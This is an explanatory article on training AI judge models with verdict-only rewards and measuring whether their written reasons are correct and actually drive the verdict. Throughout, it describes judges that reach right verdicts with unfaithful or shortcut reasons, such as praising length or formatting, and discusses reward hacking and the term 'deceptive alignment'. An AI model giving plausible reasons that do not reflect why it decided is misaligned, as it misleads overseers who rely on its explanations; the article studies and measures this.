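# Training AI judges on correct verdicts alone, and what happens to their reasons

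## Judges that write their reasons, and how they are trained

A generative judge is a language model that reads a request and one or more answers to it, writes an assessment of the answers, called its rationale, and ends with a verdict, usually on which of two answers is better. Developers use these judges to compare language models, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply rewards for training another model, called the policy model. A judge that supplies rewards is called a generative reward model. Some judges write a long thinking trace and then a shorter critique before the verdict, and a finding about one of these texts may not hold for the other.

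Judges are usually trained with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches a label recording which answer is better, and 0 when it does not, whatever the rationale contains. This verdict-only reward is meant to improve the judge's choices. Its effect on the written reasons is a separate question, which matters to anyone who reads a rationale to find out why a judge chose as it did.

### One comparison, two verdicts

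One example in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), one of the works that established the method, uses a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Two judges built on the same small Llama model compared the answers. One had only been prompted, while the other had also been trained on preference data. The prompted judge went through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, found B more complete, and chose B. The trained judge criticized A for lacking depth, then noted that the user had asked for two species and that B named three, and chose A, which the researchers count as correct. Most of what the prompted judge wrote is true, since B does list more animals, but it wrongly treated that as a merit when the user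 had asked for two.

A scalar reward model does the same job without writing any text. Developers add one layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number r(x, y), its score for answer y to request x. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that answer A is better than answer B, σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

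A scalar model gives a score without reasons. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one such model gave to three sentences about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, which describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. Liu and colleagues attribute the last result to length, which they could do only because they had built the three sentences to differ in known ways.

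### Why developers moved to written reasons

Judges were first trained to write reasons in order to make their verdicts more accurate. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to check solutions to mathematics problems. In one problem, a man cancels a 60-dollar cable package and takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus two other services that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for bundling those two. The solution overlooks "each", so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gets the wrong saving. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier worked through the steps, marked the bundle price as an error, and gave a score of 0.0015. The second score is an average over many sampled rationales. This is another advantage of the approach, because a developer can spend more computation on a hard case by having the judge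 write its assessment several times. When such a verifier chose among candidate solutions, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

Mahan and colleagues wanted judges that still work on material unlike their training data. They trained several kinds of judge on pairs of answers to mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs of the same kind, the scalar models did best, at about 94%, against 90.2% for the best judge that wrote out its reasoning. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, an older public test, the order reversed. The scalar Bradley–Terry model fell below chance, a language model trained to output a verdict with no rationale reached 70.8%, and the judge that wrote its reasoning reached 87.2%. Writing out the reasoning may not explain the whole gap between the last two, because they also had different training objectives. Another judge that wrote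 reasons was trained only on its own successful examples, and on a general-purpose dataset it hardly improved on the untrained model.

Later comparisons show smaller gains. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and generative models on the same human preference data. The best generative models beat the best scalar ones by 84.2% to 82.4% on one benchmark and by 75.1% to 73.7% on another, but used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgment. The generative approach failed when the researchers started from the model they had used for the scalar judges, so they switched to a related one already trained to reason, and that change may explain some of the gain.

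Another hope is that written reasons will make judges more transparent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scalar score combines many different human judgments into one number and leaves the assessment implicit, so a model can come to reward length or formatting without anyone noticing. A person can at least inspect a written rationale, but whether it shows why the judge chose as it did depends on how the rationale relates to the verdict.

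### From preference labels to a trained judge

A preference label records which of two answers to a request is better. People supply many of these labels, and others come from automatic checks or a stronger language model. The labels entered language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model on preference labels. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original fine-tuned model.

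Mahan and colleagues rearrange the Bradley–Terry formula so that a generative judge can replace the scalar model in the last stage. The judge compares the policy's new answer with a fixed reference answer, and p is the probability that it prefers the new one, estimated for instance from the votes of several sampled judgments. Then log(p / (1 − p)) replaces the difference between two scalar scores. The formula uses only the verdicts, so the rationale doesn't reach the policy model directly.

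The first methods trained the judge on a selection of its own outputs. In the Self-Taught Reasoner procedure, which Mahan and colleagues adapted, the judge writes a rationale and a verdict for each labelled pair, and the developers train it on the outputs whose verdict matches the label. A stronger version also uses the failures as examples of what to avoid. Both versions sort rationales by verdict alone. Zhang and colleagues warned that this filtering lets through many poor rationales, because a guess is right half the time.

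Reinforcement learning has since become the mainstream approach, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The algorithm they describe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Applied to a judge, it begins with one request and its two answers. The judge writes N judgments of the same pair, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. A simple program reads off each verdict and assigns judgment i a reward r<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. The algorithm then standardises the rewards within the group:

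$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

The result, Â<sub>i</sub>, is the advantage of judgment i, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others in its group, in units of the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the judgment gets the same advantage, from the opening sentence of the rationale to the verdict. The update raises the probability of all these tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two safeguards keep the updates small. One limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises distance from the starting model.

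Suppose the judge writes eight judgments and six match the label. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each matching judgment gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other two gets about −1.73. If only one of the eight matches, it gets about +2.65 and the rest get about −0.38 each. If all eight match or none do, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When a label is mistaken and seven of the eight judgments rightly reject it, the eighth gets the largest advantage, +2.65, which reinforces its rationale as well as its wrong verdict.

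Lai and colleagues train their judges with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm than GRPO, but use the same reward of 1 or 0. GRPO can also score each step of a solution separately instead of giving a single reward at the end. *DeepSeekMath* reports that this version did better on mathematics, but it needs a second model to score the steps.

### The data and the tests

Most preference datasets contain only labels. HelpSteer3 also includes annotators' reasons, so it is often used in research on judges' reasons. Its 40,476 comparisons cover general requests, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues had three to five people mark which answer was better and by how much, and justify the choice in one or two sentences. The reported agreement between annotators is high, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected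 for chance) of 0.89. However, the researchers computed it after keeping only the three annotations per item that agreed best and dropping items where even those three differed widely, so it is a poor measure of how often people disagree before the filtering.

Four benchmarks serve mainly to test judges:

- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains, from factual accuracy to safety. In most of them the judge must find one right answer among four, so that guessing scores 25%.
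- RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and writes each in three styles, from terse to heavily formatted. Its hard setting gives the wrong answer the more elaborate style.
- JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and tests, in the words of *AdaJudge* (2026), "objective correctness rather than subjective preference".
- PPE-Preference is the human-preference part of a larger collection that *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced. It measures agreement with the choices people made, and has no independent standard of correctness.

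Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable across papers. For example, Lai and colleagues turn RewardBench 2 into pairs, which raises the score expected from random guessing to 50%. In their original form, all four benchmarks grade only the verdict, not the rationale.

### True, supporting and load-bearing reasons

A judge's reasons can be good in several senses. They may be true, meaning they describe the two answers accurately. They may support the verdict, meaning that, if true, they would be good grounds for preferring the chosen answer, given what the user asked for. Or the verdict may depend on them, so that changing their content would change the verdict.

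A rationale can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose the judge in the ocean animals example chooses answer A, "Dolphin and shark". If its rationale is "Both answers mention sharks", that is true, but it favours neither answer, and deleting it would not change the verdict. If the rationale is "Answer B names a land animal", that would be a good reason to choose A, but it is false. If the judge actually chose A because of the word "two" in the request, correcting the rationale would not change the verdict either. If the rationale is "Answer A is the longer one", that is false, and length is not a merit here anyway. But training may have left the judge with a habit of choosing whichever answer its rationale calls longer, in which case rewriting the rationale to name B would switch the verdict to B.

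From here on, "correct reasons" are reasons that are true and support the verdict, and "load-bearing" reasons are those the verdict depends on, whether or not they are correct. A person can check whether reasons are correct by reading the rationale alongside the answers. Checking whether they are load-bearing requires changing the rationale and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Correct verdicts with bad reasons are easy to find. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, declares both factually correct, and picks the better-structured one. A human critic picks the same account but finds historical errors in the other, so the judge was wrong to call both correct. In an example from *R-Align*, the judge's reason is true but weak. A user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer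 sympathises and offers three bulleted suggestions, while the other lectures on the amygdala and exposure therapy. The judge prefers the sympathetic answer because it has a bulleted list, whereas the reference judgment prefers it for its empathy.

It is harder to tell whether the verdict depends on the rationale. The judge can still use the request and both answers directly when it produces the verdict, but this is easy to miss, partly because the verdict follows the rationale and so looks like a conclusion drawn from it. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order when preparing training data. A separate model receives the comparison together with the label and writes a justification for the label. The judge then trains on the justification followed by the label. The justification may be entirely correct, but it had no influence on the label, which was already settled on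 other grounds. Whether the finished judge comes to rely on its own rationales is a separate question.

Mahan and colleagues tried a similar method in 2024. They trained judges on rationales written to justify a known label. These judges matched the best reasoning judge on material like their training data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suspected a mismatch between these rationales and what the judge would have written itself, but left the question for further study.

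## Why a reward for the verdict alone leaves the reasons unconstrained

If a judge picks the labelled answer in 75% of its judgments, its average verdict-only reward is 0.75, whatever it wrote on the way to those verdicts. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state this as an equation. Let ξ be a comparison (the request, the two answers and the evaluation instructions), r the rationale, v the verdict and v* the label. The judge π produces r and v together, and its expected reward on the comparison is

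$$\mathbb{E}_{(r,v)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\xi)}\,\mathbf{1}[v=v^\star]=\pi(v^\star\mid\xi)$$

The term **1**[v = v*] is the reward for a single judgment. The right-hand side is the probability of the correct verdict, and r does not appear in it. Two judges that are both right 75% of the time therefore earn the same average reward, even if one points to the factual error that makes the losing answer worse and the other writes "This answer is clearer and more comprehensive" about whichever answer it picks.

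This does not mean that the rationale has no effect on the reward. The judge writes the rationale before the verdict, so the probability of the correct verdict is an average over the rationales it might write:

$$\pi(v^\star\mid\xi)=\sum_r \pi(r\mid\xi)\,\pi(v^\star\mid r,\xi)$$

A reward for the verdict alone influences a judge's reasons only when they change how likely it is to reach the correct verdict. Training then favours reasons that make that verdict more likely, whether or not the reasons are true. If the judge would reach the same verdict after any rationale, the reward does not favour one rationale over another.

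### Eight judgments, two with correct reasons

Suppose that in the earlier group of eight judgments, only two of the six that match the label give correct reasons. The other four praise the winning answer's formatting, and the two judgments with the wrong verdict also have flawed reasons. As before, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58, and each of the other two gets −1.73. The update strengthens each of the four flawed rationales as much as each of the two correct ones, so two thirds of the total positive advantage goes to flawed reasons.

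Flawed reasons still do worse on average, because they also account for both wrong verdicts. The six flawed rationales average −0.19, against +0.58 for the two correct ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this for models that solve problems with checkable answers. Let p be the share of attempts whose reasoning is correct, α the probability that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning. In a large group the average advantages approach

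$$\text{correct: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{flawed: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training on answers alone makes correct reasoning more likely. This is the best theoretical argument that a verdict-only reward improves reasons as well as verdicts.

How strongly it does so depends on β. The gap between the two averages is (α − β)/σ. In the example, p is 0.25, α is 1, and β is two thirds because four of the six flawed rationales reached the right verdict. The averages are again +0.58 and −0.19, a gap of 0.77. If none of the flawed rationales had reached the right verdict, the averages would have been +1.73 and −0.58, and the gap would have been three times as large.

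The judge also learns nothing from a group in which all eight verdicts match the label, even if six of the eight rationales are still flawed. Such groups are common. Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments, three from one model and five from another, for each of about 12,000 comparisons. In about 3,000 of these, all eight verdicts were correct but the rationales differed clearly in quality, according to the researchers' automatic scores. Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on final answers to mathematics problems. After 180 steps, it solved most of the easier training problems in nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

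### Right half the time by chance

Wang and colleagues argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that judging is much more exposed to this problem than mathematics because it has fewer possible answers. If the answer to a math problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a bad derivation will rarely produce it, so a right answer is good evidence of right reasoning. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time.

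*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for the bits of information needed to find a correct solution among a set of candidates, log₂(candidates / correct solutions). By this formula, the whole number takes about 10 bits and the verdict takes 1. A judge may have to read two long answers closely to reach the correct verdict honestly, but the label can confirm only that one bit.

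Developers who train models on mathematics know this weakness from multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. According to Wang and colleagues, these developers usually remove such questions or rewrite them so that the model must supply its own answer. Neither remedy works for a pairwise judge, because its task is to choose between two answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the argument by comparing two tasks. For mathematics they used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution, marking the reasoning and the final answer separately. For judging they used the validation part of HelpSteer3. A program checked the verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how closely each judge's critique resembled the critiques that human annotators had written. On MATH-500, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare for every model.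 On HelpSteer3 they were common:

| Judge | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 44.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% |

The first is a small model trained as a judge with a verdict-only reward, and the other two are general-purpose models prompted to judge. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

We can also use these figures to estimate β roughly for judges. Wang and colleagues report accuracies on HelpSteer3 of 65% for the small judge, 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every wrong verdict had a flawed critique, judgments with flawed critiques reached the right verdict about 45%, 58% and 54% of the time, respectively. These rates are close to the 50% that coin tosses would give, as we would expect from the argument.

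The comparison has a weakness, though, because it applies a different standard to each task. A mathematical solution passes if its reasoning is valid, while a critique passes if it resembles what a few annotators wrote in a sentence or two. If a judge finds a real fault that the annotators left out, its critique can therefore fail. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's similarity scores agreed with the labels 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the method used to calculate similarity. The standard also inflates the link between good critiques and right verdicts, because under the published scoring instructions a point counts as a match only if it favours the same answer as the human critique. A critique that argues for the wrong answer can hardly pass.

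The two tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much people agree on what counts as a good reason. A cleaner test would change only the number of possible answers, for instance by giving the same mathematics problems both as open questions and as choices between two answers. Still, the gap between very rare and 26% to 44% is large, and at least part of it probably comes from the two-way choice.

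### What pushes the reasons to drift

Drift here means that, during training, a judge's rationales move away from the reasons that decide the comparison. Guessing alone does not cause it. Wen and colleagues' analysis implies that the average advantage of any type of reasoning is its success rate minus the group's mean reward, divided by σ. Guessing therefore has a negative average advantage for a judge that is already right 75% of the time, since a guess is right only 50% of the time. Lucky guesses make the training signal noisier, but over many comparisons the unlucky ones outweigh them.

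An easy cue that correlates with the labels is more dangerous. The mathematics applies to any division of the attempts into two types, not only correct and flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues apply it to long and short reasoning, and conclude that training will favour long reasoning wherever it more often ends in the right answer, whether or not the extra length is useful. Similarly, if a judge can either check the facts or praise the more detailed answer, and praising detail matches the label more often, training strengthens that habit, including on comparisons where detail is irrelevant.

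Wang and colleagues describe how scalar reward models pick up such cues. If most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model learns to value detail or politeness everywhere. On a math problem, it may reward a detailed solution because it can't verify the result. The researchers expect generative judges to resist this better because they must write an analysis of each comparison. But if the reward depends only on the verdict, that analysis can be a stock phrase that names the cue.

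Checking can also take many steps, and the judge can make a mistake at any of them. Suppose a comparison takes twenty steps to settle and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the whole check without error only 36% of the time. If an error leaves it with a 50% chance of giving the right verdict, checking produces the right verdict 68% of the time. Where people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a judge that always chose the longer answer would be rewarded more often. A stronger judge that gets 99% of the steps right would reach the correct verdict 91% of the time by checking, so for that judge the same reward would favour checking.

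Errors in the labels reduce any advantage correct reasons have. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong at random, the difference α − β is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so with one label in five wrong, correct reasons keep three fifths of their advantage. Random errors can't reverse the advantage unless more than half of the labels are wrong, but systematic errors can. If hurried annotators tend to mark the longer answer as better even when it contains the error, a judge that praises length will earn more reward on those pairs than one that finds the error.

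### What holds the reasons in place

In some comparisons, a judge has no shortcut to the correct verdict. If two solutions have the same length and style, and one contains a mistake in the seventh line, the judge can do better than chance only by finding the mistake. Pang and Wang show how a reward for the outcome then gives credit to the steps leading up to it. Each token deserves credit equal to the change it makes in the model's probability of ending with a correct answer.

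Suppose the judge in the ocean animals comparison is equally likely to choose either answer until it writes that the user asked for two species and answer B names three. If this remark raises its chance of choosing A, the labelled answer, to 95%, the remark gets a credit of 0.45. A remark that both answers are clearly written leaves that chance unchanged and gets zero credit.

GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so it doesn't calculate this credit. But Pang and Wang prove that in large groups the updates average out to the same result, up to a scaling factor. Useful steps appear more often in successful judgments than in failed ones, while empty remarks appear equally often in both. The reward can therefore improve a rationale without anyone grading it, but only in the parts that affect the verdict. A false remark that raises the chance of the correct verdict gets as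 much credit as a true one with the same effect, and the reward doesn't discourage a polite but inaccurate aside that doesn't affect the verdict.

Pang and Wang also tested this on puzzles that gave a model a short program and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. The reward depended only on the submitted inputs, but the model learned to work backwards through the program in 85% of cases and reached about 90% accuracy. When the puzzles became harder or less familiar, it often fell back on trying whole inputs one after another. It worked backwards in less than 50% of cases on three of the four harder test sets, and its accuracy on the hardest was 6%. Adding training puzzles with exactly one solution nearly doubled how often it worked backwards on the harder sets. For judges, this suggests that the choice of training comparisons matters a great deal, and that a habit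 of checking learned on some comparisons may not carry over to others.

The other restraint is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images and text, sets out the standard GRPO objective. This objective subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. A change in the rationales that earns no extra reward still incurs this penalty.

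In an idealised case one can work out exactly where this leads. Suppose training finds the judge that maximises the expected verdict-only reward minus λ times the divergence from the starting model π₀. That judge is

$$\pi^\star(r,v\mid\xi)\;\propto\;\pi_0(r,v\mid\xi)\,e^{\mathbf{1}[v=v^\star]/\lambda}$$

Training multiplies the probability of every judgment with the correct verdict by the same factor, so the mix of rationales among correct verdicts stays the same as in the starting model. In the eight-judgment example, two of the six rationales behind correct verdicts were correct. If λ is small, the trained judge almost always gives the correct verdict, and about one third of its rationales are correct. That share rises from one quarter only because the wrong verdicts, which all had flawed rationales, have nearly disappeared.

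Real training differs from this ideal because it stops long before the optimum. All comparisons also share the same network, so a phrase that training reinforces on one pair can spread to others. The penalty is often weak. Wang and colleagues set its weight to 0.001 in their runs, so a small gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty for a large change in how the judge writes.

A verdict-only reward therefore allows a judge's reasons to drift but does not by itself make them drift. Experiments on other reasoning tasks show that both outcomes occur. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at successive points and recorded how much the probability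 of the answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model again to answer without reasoning. On tasks where its reasoning had become unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, answering directly worked about as well, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Tasks where the answer depended more on the reasoning before training also tended to be those where it did afterwards. None of these tasks involved judging, but the results suggest that a judge's rationales are most likely to drift when it can learn to pick the labelled answer without them and seldom relied on them before training.

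## Measuring whether a correct verdict comes with correct reasons

To find out whether a judge's reasons have drifted, researchers need to score the reasons as well as the verdict. Three research groups proposed ways to do this in 2026. In each, a language model compares the judge's rationale with a reference rationale that people or a stronger model wrote for the same pair of answers. A model that grades another judge's rationale this way is called a meta-judge.

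### The share of human reasons a judge recovers

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score called rationale consistency, which measures how many of the human annotators' reasons for a preference also appear in the judge's rationale. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared judging with mathematics.)

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3. The researchers had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each comparison into separate points. They told it to keep only specific faults that could be confirmed from the two answers, merge duplicates, and drop remarks that were vague or contradicted each other. The finished set has 1,000 comparisons, 250 from each of four domains, with an average of 4.4 points per comparison. The researchers read 93 randomly chosen lists and found them faithful to the original comments.

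The judge must list its own reasons, most important first, before it gives a verdict. Every judge lists the same number of reasons, for example five, so none can gain by writing a longer list. The meta-judge then compares each human reason i with each of the judge's reasons j and gives the pair a score s<sub>ij</sub> between 0 and 1. A full score requires the same point with the same key evidence, while a partial mention gets 0.25 and a vague or contradictory remark gets 0. Each reason can belong to only one match, so a single sweeping remark can't count for several human reasons. Among all the ways of pairing the two lists, the procedure uses the one with the highest total:

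$$S=\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}s_{ij}$$

Here M is a set of matched pairs. Rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over N comparisons:

$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

where H<sub>k</sub> is the list of human reasons for comparison k.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for "Tips", on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A gives four slogans that end in hashtags. Answer B gives three slogans under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, but only o3 gave reasons like theirs:

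| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

o3-mini therefore scores 0 out of 4, and o3 scores 3 out of 4. o3-mini praised B for its heading, emoji and clear layout. It treated the heading as evidence that B respected the limit, and didn't count the characters in either answer. Counting would have helped, since A's first slogan has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them.

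The example also shows how much the score depends on the annotators. They assumed that Tips was the name of a product and that the limit applied to characters, although the request makes neither clear. A judge that read the request differently could lose points for reasonable objections. Some of o3-mini's remarks, such as the one about the layout, are true but score zero, as false remarks would, because they match nothing on the human list.

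The formula has other limits. It measures only recall, so a judge that finds two human reasons and invents three more scores as well as one that finds the same two and adds three true observations. A judge that gives five reasons can match at most five of seven human ones, so its score on that comparison can't exceed 0.71. The human reasons are mostly faults, so a judge that explains its choice by the winner's merits may get little credit. The formula also doesn't include the verdict. A score of 0.4 means that the judge recovered 40% of the human reasons on average, including on comparisons where it chose the wrong answer, so it doesn't show that 60% of the judge's correct verdicts had bad reasons.

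### Nineteen models compared

Wang and colleagues measured the rationale consistency of 19 leading models, most of them from 2025. The best scored only about 0.4. More accurate models generally had higher rationale consistency, but some models with similar accuracy differed widely. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than that for o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate, and the gap appeared in all four domains. Gemini 3 Flash likewise came close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but fell well behind it in rationale consistency. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the models in each pair were nearly interchangeable as judges.

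These differences would mean little if they depended on the choice of meta-judge. To check, the researchers graded the same models with Qwen-Plus and with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that reasons before it answers. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean that one set predicted the other exactly). They typically differed by about 0.006, far less than the gap between o3 and o3-mini, which must be nearly 0.2 if o3 scores about 0.4.

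A second check used creative writing and new annotators. Three people assessed each of 350 comparisons, and the researchers kept the 207 on which all three agreed. The models ranked in much the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order), though Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

Both checks support the ranking of the models, but they don't test whether a person would match the reasons the same way, since two meta-judges can share a mistake. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because it prepared the human lists and was also one of the judges tested. Its instructions allowed it to add details from the answers to vague comments, and it might well pick the same details when it acts as a judge. This can't explain the whole ranking, since Gemini 3 Pro, from another company, was also among the best.

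Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", and cite *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). That paper uses the term for something narrower and more worrying, a model that has a different goal from the one its developers intend and hides this during training so that training will not change it. A judge that praises emoji instead of counting characters may just have learned a poor habit. Low rationale consistency is not evidence that a judge is pretending to share its developers' goal.

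### Correct verdicts that fail a check of their reasons

Lai and colleagues replaced the count of matched reasons with a pass-or-fail grade. Their meta-judge is given the request, both answers, a reference rationale and the judge's rationale. It first identifies the factors that decided the comparison in the reference, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction. It then checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge's rationale cites tone instead, the rationale fails, even if the verdicts match. A general remark that one answer is more detailed also fails.

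Let v<sub>i</sub> be the judge's verdict on comparison i and v<sub>i</sub>* the label, and let m<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the rationale passes and 0 if it fails. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails:

$$\text{spurious correctness}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i=v_i^\star,\;m_i=0]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i=v_i^\star]}$$

The fidelity score is the share of all N comparisons on which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

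$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i=v_i^\star,\;m_i=1]$$

Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on 80 of 100 comparisons, and its rationale fails on 20 of those 80. Its spurious correctness is 25% (20 of 80) and its fidelity score is 60% (60 of 100). The fidelity score equals accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. It is fairer for comparing two judges because it covers the same comparisons for both. Each judge's spurious correctness covers only the comparisons that judge got right, and one judge may have got only the easy ones right.

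Lai and colleagues applied these measures to HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. The table gives spurious correctness for general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons at length before answering.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
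| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |

On HelpSteer3, all nine judges are between 75.9% and 79.9% accurate, but their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 37.9%. Lai and colleagues conclude that models that think first give better reasons. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small Qwen3-4B, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than the chat version on all three benchmarks.

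### When one model writes the references and grades the answers

In this comparison, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, graded the other models' rationales against them, and was also one of the judges being tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on every benchmark and the highest fidelity score on two of the three. On PPE-Preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher fidelity score than Gemini 3 Pro (64.0% against 61.6%) because it gave more correct verdicts.

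The result for Gemini 3 Pro therefore largely measures its consistency with itself. Its spurious correctness of 1.6% means that when its verdict matched the label, its reasons nearly always passed its own grading. If it tends to miss some kind of fault, that fault will be missing from both its references and its judgments, and the omission will not worsen its score.

The problem is worst on RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, which supply only labels. For these benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro saw the label first and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting. So even a mistaken label gets a reference rationale, and a judge that agrees with the label passes only if it gives a similar justification. The model had more information for HelpSteer3, where it merged three annotators'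 comments and had to treat their findings as true.

The other rows are more trustworthy, though not free of the problem. The thinking version of GPT-5 had slightly lower spurious correctness than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, which we would not expect if the references strongly favoured Google's models. The circularity mainly casts doubt on the size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

Lai and colleagues also compared the grading with human judgment. People assessed 53 rationales that Qwen3-14B had written for correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, and Gemini 3 Pro's grades matched theirs with an F1 of 0.90. F1 combines precision (how many of the cases the grader picked out were right) with recall (how many of the right cases it picked out). About 60% of Qwen3-14B's rationales pass on this benchmark, so if a pass counts as the case to pick out, a grader that passed everything would reach an F1 of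 about 0.75. The result still shows real agreement, but the people compared each rationale with the same reference that Gemini 3 Pro had used, so the comparison did not test whether the references were right.

Replacing the grader changes some of the results. Given the same references, GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched Gemini 3 Pro's with an F1 of 0.91 on RewardBench 2, but 0.84 on the other two benchmarks. Agreement may be higher on RewardBench 2 because most of its comparisons have one right answer, so what decided them is less open to dispute.

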